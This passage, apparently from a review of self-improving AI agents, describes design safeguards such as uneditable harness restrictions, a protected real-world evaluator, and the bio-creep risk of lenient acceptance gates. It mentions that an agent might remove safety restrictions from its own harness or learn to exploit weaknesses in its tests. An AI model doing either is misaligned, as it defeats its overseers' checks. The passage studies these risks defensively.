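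Recent systems follow similar rules. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own harness. Because the agent might remove safety restrictions written there, all of the system's safeguards, including isolated test environments and a scan for attempts to cheat, are in parts it cannot edit. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets a system revise its evaluator, but only when the evaluator's results disagree with those of a real-world evaluator. The real-world evaluator is therefore the final check, and the system must not be able to change it.

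A protected gate may still be too lenient. Wu and colleagues credit earlier work by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon on approving updates to medical software. If a regulator accepts every update that is at most slightly worse than the last, a long series of updates can do serious harm, a problem called *bio-creep*. Sengupta's gate can allow small losses because it accepts a change when the lower bound on its estimated gain is just below zero. With a tolerance of half a point, 20 accepted changes could lower performance by 10 points in total, even though each one passed its test.

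Sengupta also states that nobody has proved his complete system safe, although its statistical components have published proofs. The agent proposes its own edits and may learn to exploit weaknesses in the test. Each edit can also change the tasks and data that the next test depends on. A protected gate and a shared budget do not solve this second problem, because the tests measure improvement only on the distribution their data came from.
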